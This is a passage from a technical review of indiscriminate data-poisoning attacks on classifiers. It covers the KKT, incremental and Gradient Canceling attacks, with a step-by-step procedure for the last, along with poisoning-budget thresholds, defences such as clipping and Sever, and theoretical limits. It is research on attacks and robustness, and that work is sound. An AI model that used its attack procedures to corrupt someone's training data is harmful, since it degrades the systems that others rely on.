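Against support vector machines, the two model-targeted attacks did about equally well with the full number of points. On Dogfish, the poisoned models' accuracies differed by at most half a percentage point. For the 15% target on MNIST-1-7, the incremental attack lowered accuracy to 85.9%, doing slightly less damage than the KKT attack. But with four-fifths of the points, the incremental attack had already lowered accuracy to 92.7%, while the KKT attack had hardly any effect.

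Against logistic regression, the incremental attack was far better. The table shows the victim's accuracy after each attack. Without poison, accuracy was 99.1% on MNIST-1-7 and 98.5% on Dogfish.

| Dataset | Intended error | Points | KKT attack | Incremental attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 5% | 756 | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% | 2,113 | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 15% | 3,907 | 97.1% | 87.1% |
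| Dogfish | 10% | 62 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| Dogfish | 20% | 120 | 99.5% | 80.7% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 181 | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The difference between two logistic losses is not concave in the features, so the incremental attacker, like the KKT attacker, has to use local search and may miss the best point. But the incremental attacker searches for only one point at a time, which Suya and colleagues found much easier than the KKT attack's search. A similar convergence guarantee holds even if the search is inexact, as long as each point achieves at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible loss difference.

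Search errors matter more for the lower bound, because the largest loss difference is in its denominator. A local search can underestimate that difference, which makes the bound too high and therefore invalid. For this reason, Suya and colleagues report no bounds for logistic regression. A guaranteed overestimate of the difference would give a valid but looser bound. Lu and colleagues later derived a threshold that doesn't require this search.

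Suya and colleagues also compared their attack with methods that maximise the victim's loss directly. On MNIST-1-7 with a 30% budget, their attack lowered the accuracy of a support vector machine to 84.3%, compared with 92.9% for the minimax attack and about 97% for two gradient attacks. With a 5% budget, the differences were small, with accuracies of 96.2%, 97.0% and 98.7% respectively. The comparison may somewhat favour the new attack, because they clipped the other attacks' points to valid pixel values after generating them, which can weaken poison optimised without that limit. They also made 100 copies of each point in one of the gradient attacks to save time.

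### The cheapest of many bad models

An attacker who wants a 10% error rate usually doesn't care which model produces it, so they can choose one that fits the clean data well, as the convergence theorem suggests. Suya and colleagues tested this on MNIST-1-7. They compared the targets used by Koh and colleagues with new ones of their own that had about the same error rates but lower loss on the clean data. The table shows how many poisoning points it took to get 0.1-close to each target.

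| Intended error | Clean loss, original target | Clean loss, improved target | Points, original | Points, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,255 | 1,767 | 2,170 | 1,340 |
| 10% | 4,941 | 3,233 | 5,810 | 2,432 |
| 15% | 5,428 | 4,642 | 6,762 | 3,206 |

For the 10% error target, the improved target model took 2,432 points. That is well below the earlier experiment's lower bound of 3,850, which was valid only for one particular model with about that error rate. A better target model might take even fewer.

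Finding the true minimum requires minimising the number of points needed over all models that are inaccurate enough. For a fixed target and a convex loss, solving a convex problem gives this number, apart from rounding. But the set of inaccurate models is not convex. In the one-feature example, a weight of −1 misclassifies all the data and a weight of 3 misclassifies none, and with more features there can be many separate ways to misclassify a tenth of the data. Heuristics for choosing targets can reduce the number of points known to suffice without showing that no smaller number would.

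### Computing minimum budgets exactly

The mixed-integer method of Sosnin and colleagues needs no target model. It fixes the number of training points that the attacker may alter and looks for the most test errors those changes can cause. Solving the problem for one point, then two, and so on gives the smallest number of points that can cause a chosen amount of damage. If the solver runs out of time, its certificate can still give a lower bound on that number. For example, if it proves that altering 10 points can't push accuracy below 90%, an attacker who wants to do so needs to alter at least 11.

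For label flips, Sosnin and colleagues also use a search that retrains the model on many candidate sets at once. When the budget is very small, such as four flips or fewer, this search can try every combination and so prove which is worst. Their artificial dataset has 100 training points, so there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Earlier certification methods, which bound the effect of the poison more loosely, could not guarantee accuracy above 0% in any of these experiments. The resulting minimum budgets count altered points, so they are not directly comparable with the number of points an attacker would have to add.

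A theoretical result also suggests that minimum budgets are hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who flips training labels to change the prediction for one chosen test point. The minimum budget here is the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test point the desired class. The paper proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, like the search for the most damaging set of flips.

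The proof encodes the classic problem of finding the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link. Each node and each link becomes a training point, and the attacker can change the test point's class by flipping the labels of exactly such a set of nodes. The result shows that finding a minimum budget can be intractable even for a linear classifier and a single prediction, though it does not directly cover untargeted attacks.

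Gupta and colleagues therefore compute a lower and an upper bound:

- *Lower bound.* They split the training data into parts, find the exact minimum for each part with an integer program, and add up the results. Any set of flips that works for the whole dataset also works within each part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum.
- *Upper bound.* They add many copies of the test point with the desired label, train a classifier, and count how many original training labels it contradicts. Flipping those labels is one valid solution, though perhaps not the smallest.

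The bounds are often far apart. On a census dataset with 80,136 training points, the lower bound averaged 87 flips and the upper bound 2,542. On a set of film-review sentences with 768 features, the lower bound averaged zero and the upper bound 1,142. One likely reason is that a linear classifier with hundreds of features can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred points, so a small part of the data may need no flips.

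A set of flips that works by this definition may also fail in practice, because the victim's training does not have to choose the classifier that fits the flipped labels. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels that gave the upper bound and retrained, the test point received the desired class nearly every time on some datasets, but only 33% of the time on the census data. Suya and colleagues' bound does account for the victim's training loss, but it requires the target model to be fixed in advance.

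## The share of poisoned data below which a model cannot be produced

In 2023, Lu and colleagues derived a threshold for the share of poisoned data below which no poisoned data can make training produce a chosen target model. Computing the threshold takes only one pass over the clean data, without the training or the search for the worst point that Suya and colleagues' lower bound requires.

### Reachable models

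The threshold comes from the same gradient condition as the KKT attack. Let g be the average gradient of the loss over the clean data at the target's parameters, and let p be the average gradient over the poisoned data. The clean data make up 1/(1 + ε) of the mixed dataset and the poison ε/(1 + ε). A target is reachable if, for some allowed poison, the two gradients weighted by these shares add up to zero. Multiplying by 1 + ε gives

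g + εp = 0.

If the loss is convex, the target then minimises the training loss. The condition leaves out the penalty on large weights.

An attacker who can produce a model with one budget can also produce it with any larger budget, as long as the attacker may also submit ordinary data. For example, if a 5% budget is enough, an attacker with 10% can use about 5.2% for the same poison and 4.8% for a representative copy of the clean data. The mixed dataset then has the same composition as before, so training produces the same model.

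### Reducing the condition to one dimension

For a linear classifier with target weights w, let t = y(w·x) be the label times the target's score, which is positive when the target classifies the point correctly. The losses used for classification depend only on t, and the gradient at a point is ℓ′(t) · yx. Taking the inner product of the reachability condition with w turns it into an equation between two numbers:

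w·g = ε · (average of −t·ℓ′(t) over the poison).

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so −t·ℓ′(t) measures how strongly a poisoned point pulls the weights away from zero. If w·g is positive, the clean data pull the weights toward zero, and the poison has to balance that pull. If each poisoned point can pull away from zero by at most K, the budget must be at least w·g/K.

If the attacker can use any inputs, this budget is also enough, apart from rounding. The attacker puts all the poison at one location where yx is a multiple of g. The poison's gradient then lies on the same line as the clean gradient, so if their components along w cancel, the whole gradients cancel.

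If w·g is negative, the poison has to pull w toward zero instead. The standard classification losses don't limit how strongly it can pull, because a point that the target model misclassifies can lie arbitrarily far from the decision boundary, so any positive amount of poisoned data is enough.

### Where the constant for logistic regression comes from

For the logistic loss, the outward pull of a point is t/(1 + e^t). Moving a correctly classified point further out increases t, but the target also fits the point better, which shrinks its gradient. The pull is largest where (t − 1)e^t = 1, at t ≈ 1.278, and its value there is t − 1 ≈ 0.278. Mathematicians write this number as W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function, defined by W(z)·e^W(z) = z. The threshold is therefore

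τ = max(0, w·g / W(1/e)) ≈ max(0, 3.6 · w·g).

The same constant had appeared in work on machine teaching. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, asked how few examples can teach a learner an exact set of weights θ when there are no other data. The examples only have to outweigh the penalty (λ/2)·‖θ‖² that is added to the total loss. For models without a constant term, logistic regression needs λ‖θ‖²/0.278 examples and a support vector machine needs λ‖θ‖², both rounded up. Linear regression with the same penalty needs only one.

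### Comparing the losses

The one-feature example from the previous section shows how much the threshold depends on the loss. Every clean point has label × position = +1, so any negative weight misclassifies all of them. For logistic regression and a target weight of −2, the average clean gradient is −0.881. Multiplying it by −2 gives w·g = 1.76, and dividing that by 0.278 gives a threshold of 633%. The table compares this threshold with those for a target weight of −0.1 and for other losses.

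| Loss | Largest outward pull of one point | τ for weight −0.1 | τ for weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, with any label allowed | unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1 | 10% | 200% |
| Logistic | 0.278 | 19% | 633% |

The 10% figure for the hinge loss matches the ten points per hundred that Suya and colleagues' bound gives when the attacker can place points far enough out.

With the squared loss, the attacker can create a gradient of any size by choosing a label far enough from the prediction. In the small regression from earlier, one point at x = 100, y = −10 moves the slope from 1 to exactly 0, whereas the attacker needed 112 points when x and y had to stay between −3 and 3. Lu and colleagues showed that an arbitrarily small share of poison can steer a least-squares fit to any chosen target. In their experiment on artificial data, the attack reached the same target with every share they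 tried, but smaller shares required points further from the clean data.

The contrast between regression and classification depends partly on the labels. A least-squares learner that accepts only the labels +1 and −1 also has a threshold, because the outward pull of one point is then at most 1/4.

The other extreme is a loss that is zero for every correctly classified point. Such a point has no pull, so no amount of poison can produce a target that misclassifies any of the clean data. Lu and colleagues give a smooth example of such a loss, but note that it may not be sensible in practice.

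### Limits on the inputs

The threshold assumes that the attacker can use any input. A filter or a range of valid values limits the attacker's options, so it can raise the required budget but never lower it. For the logistic target of −0.1, the best poison has a label × position product of about −12.8. If this product cannot go below −1, the required budget rises from 19% to 111%. For the target of −2, the best poison has a product of −0.64, which is within the limit, so the required budget stays the same.

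Many classifiers have a built-in limit of this kind, because the constant b in the score acts as the weight of a feature that always equals 1 and that the attacker cannot change. For these classifiers, a budget above τ may still be too small to produce the model.

The threshold τ therefore takes less computation than Suya and colleagues' bound but can be much weaker. With the hinge loss, a target of −0.1 and label × position no lower than −1, their bound rises to 100 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, while τ stays at 10%.

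### The Gradient Canceling attack

To find poison that produces a given target, Lu and colleagues developed Gradient Canceling, which works as follows:

1. Compute the average clean gradient g at the target. This never changes during the attack.
2. Start with a random sample of clean examples as the poison.
3. Compute the poison's average gradient p at the target, and the remaining error ½‖g + εp‖².
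4. Move every poisoned point a small step in the direction that reduces this error, and return it to the feasible set if it has left.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps, 1,000 times in the experiments.

The attack doesn't require retraining the victim model or inverting a Hessian, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation. In the experiments, the attacker changed only the features and kept each example's original label.

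The KKT attack minimises the same kind of error, but it reduces the poison to a few locations and, for the hinge loss, solves a convex problem exactly. Gradient Canceling moves each point separately by gradient descent, so it works with any smooth loss, including a neural network's, but it can stop at a poor local optimum. Lu and colleagues also used much less accurate target models than Koh and colleagues did.

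### Testing the threshold

The clearest tests used two-class logistic regression, for which the formula is exact if the inputs are unrestricted. On an artificial dataset with two features and 200 points, Lu and colleagues chose many target models that misclassified everything. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the budget was at least τ. Results were similar with ten features and on the digits 1 and 7. With more features, the attack tended to need a budget further above τ, probably because the optimisation was harder.

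An even smaller test used three training points and a target with exactly twice the clean model's weights. Doubling the weights changes none of the predictions, yet the threshold for this target is about two-thirds. With a budget of 52%, the attack failed at every step size tried. Dividing the target's weights by 1.1 lowered the threshold to 51%, and the attack then succeeded immediately with the same budget.

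For a problem with c classes, Lu and colleagues proved that the budget must be at least w·g/W((c − 1)/e), where w and g cover the weights of all the classes. With ten classes, the denominator is about 1.10 instead of 0.278, so the proven threshold is about a quarter of what the two-class formula gives. They still report the two-class value for all their models because they found that it better predicts when the attack succeeds. The values of τ in the next table are therefore predictions, not proven minimums.

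They used as a target a logistic regression that an earlier attack, TGDA, had produced on the ten MNIST digits with a 100% budget. The two-class formula gives this model a threshold of 233%, even though 100% had been enough to produce it. The ten-class formula gives about 59%, which is consistent with TGDA's success. With the same 100% budget, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points, compared with 9.0 for TGDA. When Gradient Canceling fails below the reported τ on ten classes, as it did in further tests on MNIST, a small budget may therefore not be the reason.

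### Measured damage

Logistic regression on MNIST is normally 92.35% accurate. Gradient Canceling lowered its accuracy by 22.97 percentage points with a 3% budget and by 63.83 points with a 10% budget. TGDA, which follows the gradient of the victim's loss without a target model, lowered it by only 2.79 and 4.01 points with the same budgets. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model tested by Lu and colleagues lost. TinyImageNet is another collection of small photographs, and the ResNets are deep networks for classifying images.

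| Model and data | Clean accuracy | 3% budget | 10% budget | Budget of τ | Target's own loss | TGDA, 3% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 69.66 (τ = 115%) | 70.87 | 2.79 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.04% | 6.10 | 9.77 | 19.05 (τ = 248%) | 20.03 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.77 (τ = 98%) | 24.78 | 1.11 |
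| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 19.98 (τ = 129%) | 21.69 | 5.54 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 22.79 (τ = 108%) | 24.77 | 4.42 |

When the budget equals τ, the victim becomes almost as inaccurate as the target, as the theory predicts. But much smaller budgets also do a lot of harm. With 10% poison, logistic regression loses 90% as much accuracy as the target does, although even the proven threshold for this target is about 29%. Training produces a different model that is nearly as bad as the target.

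This also shows a problem with the procedure Lu and colleagues recommend for choosing a target. They generate several targets, discard those whose threshold exceeds the budget, attack with the rest and keep the most damaging. An attacker with a 3% budget following this procedure would have discarded the target that lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 23 points.

They also let the attacker replace random clean examples instead of only adding poison. With 3% poison, replacing examples increased the damage by no more than 0.25 points on any of the three MNIST models.

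### Clipping and defences

The largest effects depend on poisoned images with impossible pixel values. Lu and colleagues repeated the MNIST attack with the poison clipped to the range of the clean data, and tested both versions against Sever, a defence that removes points with outlying gradients. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy logistic regression lost.

| Budget | Unclipped | Unclipped, with Sever | Clipped | Clipped, with Sever |
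|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 64 | 60 | 27 | 26 |
| 100% | 67 | 65 | 29 | 28 |

Clipping cut the damage by more than half at every budget, and by more than Sever did, so a simple check for valid pixel values is the more effective defence here. Once the poison was in range, Sever reduced the damage only a little further, even though it removed as many points as the attacker had added. A real defender would have to guess that number. The clipped attack still did far more harm to logistic regression than the TGDA attack did.

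On the convolutional network, with a 3% poisoning budget, clipping reduced the drop in accuracy from 9.6 to 5.9 points, and Sever reduced it further to 4.4. Two other defences reduced the drop by less than one point in every MNIST test. One removes the points with the most influence on the model, and the other trains on the worst of several randomly altered copies of each example.

Lu and colleagues also tested a partition-voting defence, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote. With a poisoning budget of 0.8% and 3,000 parts, it reduced the damage to logistic regression from 8.3 to 4.2 points. However, when there was no attack, splitting the data lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for logistic regression and 6.0 points for the convolutional network. The undefended network lost only 2.8 points to the attack.

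### One target model or any inaccurate model

Like Suya and colleagues' bound, τ applies to a single target model, and equally inaccurate models can have very different thresholds. In the one-feature example, weights of −2 and −0.001 both misclassify every clean point, but their thresholds for logistic regression are 633% and 0.18%. The threshold keeps falling toward zero as the weight approaches zero, so τ gives no positive minimum for the amount of poisoned data needed to misclassify every clean point.

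The poison for this target has a label × position product of about −1,278, which a filter would easily catch. If the product cannot go below −10, producing any negative weight takes a budget of more than 10%. In this example, there is a minimum budget for the error rate only because the inputs are bounded.

Shrinking the target also works on real data. Lu and colleagues halved the weights of their MNIST target, which made it less confident without changing its predictions. For logistic regression, the reported τ fell from 115% to 54%, and the damage from a 3% budget rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points. With a 100% budget, the victim lost 79.55 points, more than the target's own 70.87, so training must have produced a different, worse model.

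Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be computationally feasible to check the threshold of every model that is inaccurate enough.

For neural networks, the proven condition uses only the gradient of the last layer's weights, so an attacker with a budget below the threshold still cannot produce the target model. A budget above the threshold does not guarantee success, because the gradients of all the other layers must also cancel, and the attacker can influence the last layer's inputs only by changing the images. Even if every gradient is zero, the target may not be a minimum, or training from another starting point may never reach it.

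### Later work

A classifier on top of a frozen neural network avoids most of these complications, because only its last, linear layer is trained and the loss is convex. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked such classifiers on CIFAR-10. With a 3% budget and no limits on the images, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 60.2%. The poisoned images looked like noise, and their pixel values were about 100 times larger than those of clean images. When the attack had to keep pixel values in range and the images close to real ones, accuracy fell by 2.5 points instead of 29.5.

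The attack was limited less by its budget than by the difficulty of finding realistic images that the frozen network would turn into harmful features. When Lu, Yang and colleagues let the attacker set the features directly, 3% poison lowered accuracy by 36.6 points, almost exactly as much as the target. They therefore developed an attack that first computes the harmful features and then searches for images that resemble real photographs but produce similar features. With the same budget, it lowered accuracy by up to 14.4 points.

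Gradient Canceling has also become a standard test attack. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, used it to evaluate eight methods that try to remove the influence of chosen training points without retraining from scratch. They gave each method the full list of poisoned points, but none could undo every kind of poisoning tested. A victim who identifies the poison after training may therefore still have to retrain.

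Other researchers have applied the threshold to attacks on a single prediction. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) builds a target model for each test example from the gradient of the loss on that example with the wrong label. It then computes τ for this target to estimate how hard the example is to attack. The bound again applies only to the constructed target, and another model that misclassifies the same example might need less poison.

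*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) offers defenders a guarantee that covers every target at once. It calculates a range for each parameter that contains every value training could reach under a specified attack. If every model within these ranges is accurate, the attack cannot succeed. The ranges can also contain models that no poison would produce, so a failed certification does not show that an attack exists.

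All these thresholds and ranges assume that the attacker chooses the poison before training starts. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who sees the current model and can send new poisoned points at every training step. In their experiments, as little as 1% poisoned data reduced a neural network's accuracy to that of random guessing. The threshold does not apply to this attack, because the poison does not have to cancel the clean gradient at one fixed model.

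## Why some datasets resist poisoning and others do not

A poisoning threshold applies to one target model, so it does not explain why the same amount of poison ruins one classifier and barely affects another. Suya and colleagues (2023) ran the same attacks on several datasets, then asked how much damage a perfect attacker could do to each.

### The same attacks on seven datasets

Four attacks were tested on support vector machines and logistic regressions trained without any filter: the influence, KKT and minimax attacks, and the incremental attack, which adds one point at a time. Each attack had a 3% budget. The four mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage differed by a factor of more than ten between datasets. The table shows the error rate before poisoning and how many percentage points the best attack added.

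| Dataset | Task | Clean error, SVM | Added, SVM | Added, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST-6-9 | digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Adult | income, from census records | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| MNIST-4-9 | digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Dogfish | photographs of dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Enron | spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 |
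| Filtered Enron | spam | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 |

Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to a dataset's vulnerability. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the clean model's decision boundary. The clean model makes almost no mistakes on it, yet it is as vulnerable as the original. Adult has by far the highest clean error, but poisoning adds little to it.

The Dogfish figure is approximate, and the paper's text puts it at about 9 points. The attackers could see the test data, and Dogfish has few images and many features, so the poison exploited peculiarities of the test set. With a 3% budget, the error rate reached 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images. Suya and colleagues considered both error rates because the test error alone would have greatly overstated the damage to fresh data.

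Suya and colleagues also criticise earlier evaluations. Some used very small datasets and did not compare the attack with others. Lu and colleagues tested few convex models and datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues and Koh and colleagues used some invalid poisoned points, such as images with impossible pixel values, which can make a dataset look much more vulnerable than it is. When Suya and colleagues allowed pixel values up to 10 instead of 1, the 3% budget raised the error on MNIST-1-7 by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 under the normal limit.

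Simple label flipping reveals less about such differences. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that models classified MNIST digits more accurately than Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing after poisoning, but they had also done so beforehand. The clearest difference was between learners, as flipped labels hurt logistic regression and linear support vector machines more than a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

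### The best possible attack

The four attacks may have failed on MNIST-1-7 because the dataset is hard to poison or because none of them is good enough. To distinguish these explanations, Suya and colleagues define an optimal attack in two ways:

- *For a finite sample*, it is the set of at most εn feasible points that gives the victim's trained model the highest error rate on the true distribution.
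- *For a distribution*, the clean sample is replaced by the distribution it came from. The attacker chooses a distribution of poison within the feasible set and an amount δ of at most ε. The victim then minimises the expected clean loss plus δ times the expected loss on the poison.

The second version is easier to analyse because it has no sampling noise. A theorem links the two. With high probability, the error rates that the two optimal attacks cause differ by at most 2ρ√(t/b), under these conditions:

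- There are enough clean examples that the average loss of every possible model is within t of its true value.
- The loss is strongly convex, with constant b, so two models with nearly the lowest loss must have similar parameters.
- The error rate changes by at most ρ for each unit of change in the parameters.

A suitable penalty on large weights provides the strong convexity, and the last condition holds if the data are not too concentrated at any point. However, the agreement can require a lot of data. If ρ = 1 and b = 0.09, the penalty strength in most of the experiments, guaranteeing agreement to within 7 percentage points requires t to be about 0.0001, which takes about 100 million examples, ignoring constants. The theorem justifies studying distributions in principle, but it guarantees little for a dataset of 13,000 images.

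An optimal attack never does less damage with a larger budget, because the attacker can use the surplus on ordinary data. Several of the tested attacks did less damage on Enron as their budget grew, so they were not optimal there.

### An exact answer in one dimension

Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack for two equally common classes whose single feature follows a bell curve in each class. Suppose the class averages are −5 and 5, the standard deviation is 2 in both, and the attacker has a 3% budget and can place points anywhere from −u to u, with u = 20. To keep the problem tractable, they restrict the classifier's weight to 1 or −1, so training chooses only the sign of the weight and the constant b. The argument has three steps:

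1. *Reduce the poison to two locations.* The most misleading points are x = −20 labelled +1 and x = 20 labelled −1. Each point's hinge loss pulls b up, down or not at all, always with the same strength. The attacker can therefore move all the poison to these two locations without changing the total pull on b, and the loss on the poison never falls.
2. *Check whether the poison can reverse the weight.* A classifier with the weight −1 has an average hinge loss of about 6 on the clean data, while the correct one has almost none. But the reversed classifier fits the poison perfectly, and the correct one has a loss of 1 + u on each poisoned point. Reversal therefore requires 0.03 · (1 + u) to be about 6, which means that u must be about 200. If the attacker could place points that far out, the error rate would jump from 0.6% to 99.4%.
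3. *Otherwise, shift the boundary.* With u = 20, reversal is impossible, so the attacker puts all the poison at one end. The boundary moves from 0 to about 0.99, where the clean data pull back just as strongly, and the error rate rises from 0.6% to 1.2%.

A wide gap between the classes makes reversal harder, and a small spread leaves few points near the boundary. However, the formula gives the error rate after poisoning, which can be high even when poisoning adds little to it. If the standard deviation is 4 instead of 2, poisoning raises the error rate only from 10.6% to 10.7%.

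The restriction on the weight also obscures much of how distant poison helps the attacker, because u makes no difference until it is large enough for reversal. In simulations without the restriction, distant poison made the trained weight smaller. This brought the scores of the clean points closer together, so a small change in b misclassified many of them. Once u was large enough, the error rate rose steadily as u increased, and it rose more when the classes had a larger spread.

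### Separation, spread and feasible-set size

For data with many features, Suya and colleagues measure the same properties along the direction of the clean model's weights w. For example, a classifier might have two features between 0 and 1 and weights (4, −2). If its two classes are equally common and have average features (0.2, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4), their average values of w·x are −0.4 and 2.0. The standard deviations of w·x within the classes might be 0.1 and 0.7.

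| Quantity | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Separation (Sep) | Distance between the class averages of w·x | 2.0 − (−0.4) = 2.4 |
| Spread (SD) | Square root of the average variance of w·x within a class, weighted by class frequency | √((0.01 + 0.49)/2) = 0.5 |
| Feasible-set size (Size) | Largest minus smallest value of w·x that a poisoned point can have | 4 − (−2) = 6 |

Doubling the weights and the constant doubles all three quantities without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size, which are 4.8 and 0.4 here. Datasets with higher ratios should be more resistant to poisoning.

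If each feature has its own allowed range, Size is found by multiplying the width of each range by the absolute value of that feature's weight and adding the results. Every feature with a non-zero weight therefore adds to Size and gives the attacker more room, which fits Steinhardt and colleagues' explanation of why text is easy to poison.

For the hinge loss, they also prove that the error rate under the optimal attack is at most

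(average clean loss) + ε · (1 + Size).

This is the minimax bound evaluated at the clean model. That model's loss on a poisoned point is at most 1 + Size if its decision boundary passes through the feasible set. Separation and spread affect the bound through the clean loss. If that loss is 0.05 in the example, a 3% budget can't raise the error rate above 26%. If Size were 60, the bound would be 188%, which is too high to rule out any error rate.

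Searching for a better model than the clean one gave tighter, though approximate, upper bounds of 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. A perfect attacker might therefore do much more damage to MNIST-1-7 than any known attack. The failure of four attacks and the dataset's high ratios suggest that MNIST-1-7 is robust but do not prove it.

### How well the ratios predict damage

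The table compares the ratios with the error that poisoning added to support vector machines.

| Dataset | Added error, points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST-6-9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST-4-9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

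The ratios sort the datasets into the right groups, and the vulnerable IMDB film review dataset also fits, with a Sep/Size of only 0.002. The ratios are less reliable for ranking datasets within a group.

Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues left out the test points that the clean model already misclassified. Including those points lowers Adult's Sep/SD from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. They had a good reason to exclude them, since poisoning can't turn an existing mistake into a new one. The choice made little difference for the other datasets.

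Two experiments on altered versions of MNIST-1-7 tested whether the ratios cause the differences. Doubling the range of pixel values lowered Sep/Size from 0.23 to 0.12 without affecting Sep/SD, and the added error rose from 2.4 to 3.6 points. Replacing images far from the decision boundary with copies of images close to it also lowered Sep/Size to 0.12, but it lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55 as well, and the added error rose to 8.1 points. Because the drop in Sep/Size alone had raised the added error to only 3.6 points, most of the remaining increase probably came from the lower Sep/SD.

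The ratios depend on the learner as well as the data. They did not predict the damage when Suya and colleagues compared two neural networks with very different designs.

### Filtering and better features

If the ratios matter, a defender can try to raise them. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters, which shrink the feasible set, raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and reduced the added error from 31.9 to 25.6 points. Sep/SD stayed at 1.18, which may be why Enron remained so vulnerable. The filters helped more on MNIST-1-7, cutting the added error from 7.7 points to 1.0 at a budget of 10%, but they also doubled the clean error rate to 2.4%. On Dogfish, they roughly halved the damage.

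Better features can improve both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from neural networks that had learned from clean images. The attacker could set every feature directly to any value within the range found in clean data. When the feature network was deeper and trained for longer, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the added error was −0.98.

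The training data for these networks included images of trucks and ships. When Suya and colleagues removed those images, the correlation weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. Both experiments used only a few networks, so the exact correlations mean little, but longer training was still associated with less damage.

### Limits that apply to every learner

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below e once the corrupted share of the examples, η, reaches e/(1 + e). This classic limit applies to the worst case, where nothing is known about the data distribution.

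The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose e is 10% and there are two possible rules. Rule A labels the input u positive and w negative, while rule B does the reverse. Both rules label a third input, v, positive.

- If rule A is true, 100 clean positive examples contain 10 copies of u and 90 of v. The adversary adds 10 copies of w labelled positive.
- If rule B is true, 100 clean positive examples contain 10 copies of w and 90 of v. The adversary adds 10 copies of u labelled positive.

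The learner sees 90 copies of v and 10 each of u and w in both cases. The adversary does the same with the negative examples. Whatever labels the learner chooses for u and w, it misclassifies 10% of the positive or negative examples under at least one of the rules.

Collecting more data does not help, because the proportions stay the same. Even just below the limit, learning takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to e/Δ², where Δ is how far η is below the limit.

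This bound is pessimistic for many real datasets because the proof uses a worst-case distribution. In that distribution, no other example gives information about the labels of u and w, so ten fake examples exactly cancel ten real ones. In a real dataset, a linear classifier can learn how to label one image of a 7 from thousands of other images of 7s.

Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, worked out when this is enough to protect ordinary hinge-loss training. Suppose every input has length at most 1 and some classifier separates the clean data with a margin γ, meaning that no clean point lies within γ of its boundary. Suppose also that, whichever direction the weights point in, nearly every clean point has a share ρ of the data at almost the same distance from the boundary. Training then classifies nearly all clean data correctly if

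(1 − η) · ρ · γ · n > 2 · S,

where n is the number of training examples and S is the greatest length that any sum of corrupted points, each multiplied by its label, can have.

The proof works because the pulls of all the points on the weights must balance at the end of training. If the model misclassified a typical clean point, many similar points would also pull the weights towards the correct classifier, and the corrupted points could not balance them. For example, with 1,000 examples, 5% corruption, a margin of 0.2 and ρ = 0.6, the left side is 114, while the right side is only 100 even if all 50 corrupted points pull in the same direction. An attacker who can only flip labels usually has less influence, because the flipped points pull in many different directions.

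Talwar's conditions resemble Suya and colleagues' three quantities. A margin requires the classes to be separated, density limits how thinly the clean data can spread, and S depends on where the attacker can place points.

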